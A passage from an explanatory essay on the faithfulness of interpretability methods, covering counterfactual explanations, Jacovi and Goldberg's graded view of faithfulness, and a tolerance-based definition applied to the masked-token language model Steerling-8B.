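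A *counterfactual* explanation gives an input that would have received a different label. If it is the nearest such input, every closer input has the same label as the original. In the example above, the nearest input to 1 with a different label is about 0.71, so every input within about 0.29 of 1 is labelled "large". Practical algorithms usually search for a nearby counterfactual without proving that it is the nearest, which gives no such guarantee.

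### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Many of these results refute a method by finding a model or an input on which it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, predict that researchers will keep finding such counterexamples. They argue that an interpretation approximates a model's reasoning and so by definition loses information, which means the two must differ on some inputs. They conclude that asking whether or not a method is faithful is unproductive, because the answer will nearly always be no.

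The conclusion is sensible, but an interpretation can lose information without being wrong, as the yes-or-no algorithm for finding the larger of two numbers showed. If there are more possible reasoning processes than interpretations, some processes must share an interpretation, but that interpretation could be true of every process that shares it. The argument works better for explanations that predict the output, such as a straight line fitted to a curve, because the detail they lose appears as error in their predictions.

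Jacovi and Goldberg propose grading faithfulness by model and task, since a method might be faithful enough for judging film reviews but not for answering questions. They also propose grading it by region of the input space, down to a single input. The domain of validity for 2x − 1 is a grade of the second kind. A counterexample at x = −1 refutes the claim that the line describes the model everywhere, but is irrelevant to the claim that it is accurate to 0.01 between 0.9 and 1.1.

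They also warn against grading explanations by how convincing they are. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would learn when to trust the model, and so do better at their task, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's decisions.

### Training a model for the interventions

A recent definition specifies which changes an attribution must predict and how accurately. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call an attribution faithful relative to a family of interventions and a tolerance ξ if it meets two conditions. One is *agreement*, which requires the change predicted from the scores to be close to the change that actually occurs:

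|actual change − predicted change| ≤ ξ.

The other is *validity*, which requires the changed inputs or internal states to be of a kind that occurred in training or that training explicitly prepared the model to handle.

The line for x² meets the agreement condition at x = 1 if the interventions move x by at most 0.1 and ξ is 0.01. When x moves to 1.1, the predicted rise in the output is 0.2 and the actual rise is 0.21. The same explanation fails if the interventions can move x to 1.5, because the predicted rise there is 1 and the actual rise is 1.25.

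Validity addresses a problem with removing words from a language model's input. Researchers often replace a word with zeros or a random token, which may produce an input unlike anything in the training data. The output may then change because the input is strange rather than because the word mattered. Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs avoid this by training their own model, Steerling-8B, to fill in masked tokens. The share of tokens masked varies during training, so inputs with gaps resemble the training data. A token's score is the output's logit on the full input minus its logit with that token masked.

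When one token is masked at a time, its score automatically matches the measured effect, because the score *is* that effect. Adding the scores may not give the effect of masking several tokens together. With f(x, y) = x + xy at (1, 1), removing x alone lowers the output by 2 and removing y alone lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 2 rather than 3. The definition of the family of interventions should therefore specify whether it includes joint changes. A score's meaning can also be unclear when the mask is familiar to the model, because a model trained to fill gaps can sometimes guess the missing word from its neighbours. The word may then get a low score even though the model used the information it carried.

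Steerling-8B also has scores for named concepts, which it adds to produce each logit:

logit = sum of the concepts' contributions + remainder.

The sum is exact because the model computes the logit this way, whereas an attribution graph becomes exact by adding an error term afterwards. Madsen and colleagues require the concepts to account for at least a chosen share of the prediction and require the remainder to be reported. They treat label accuracy as a separate condition, because a concept's score can correctly predict the effect of an edit even if leakage has made its label incomplete.

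Building these conditions into training doesn't prove that the finished model meets them. Jacovi and Goldberg caution that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone tests it. They cite attention weights, which some researchers considered interpretable by design until later work cast doubt on their faithfulness. Researchers could test Steerling-8B by predicting the effects of joint maskings and concept edits from the scores alone, then running the model and counting how many predictions fall within the tolerance.
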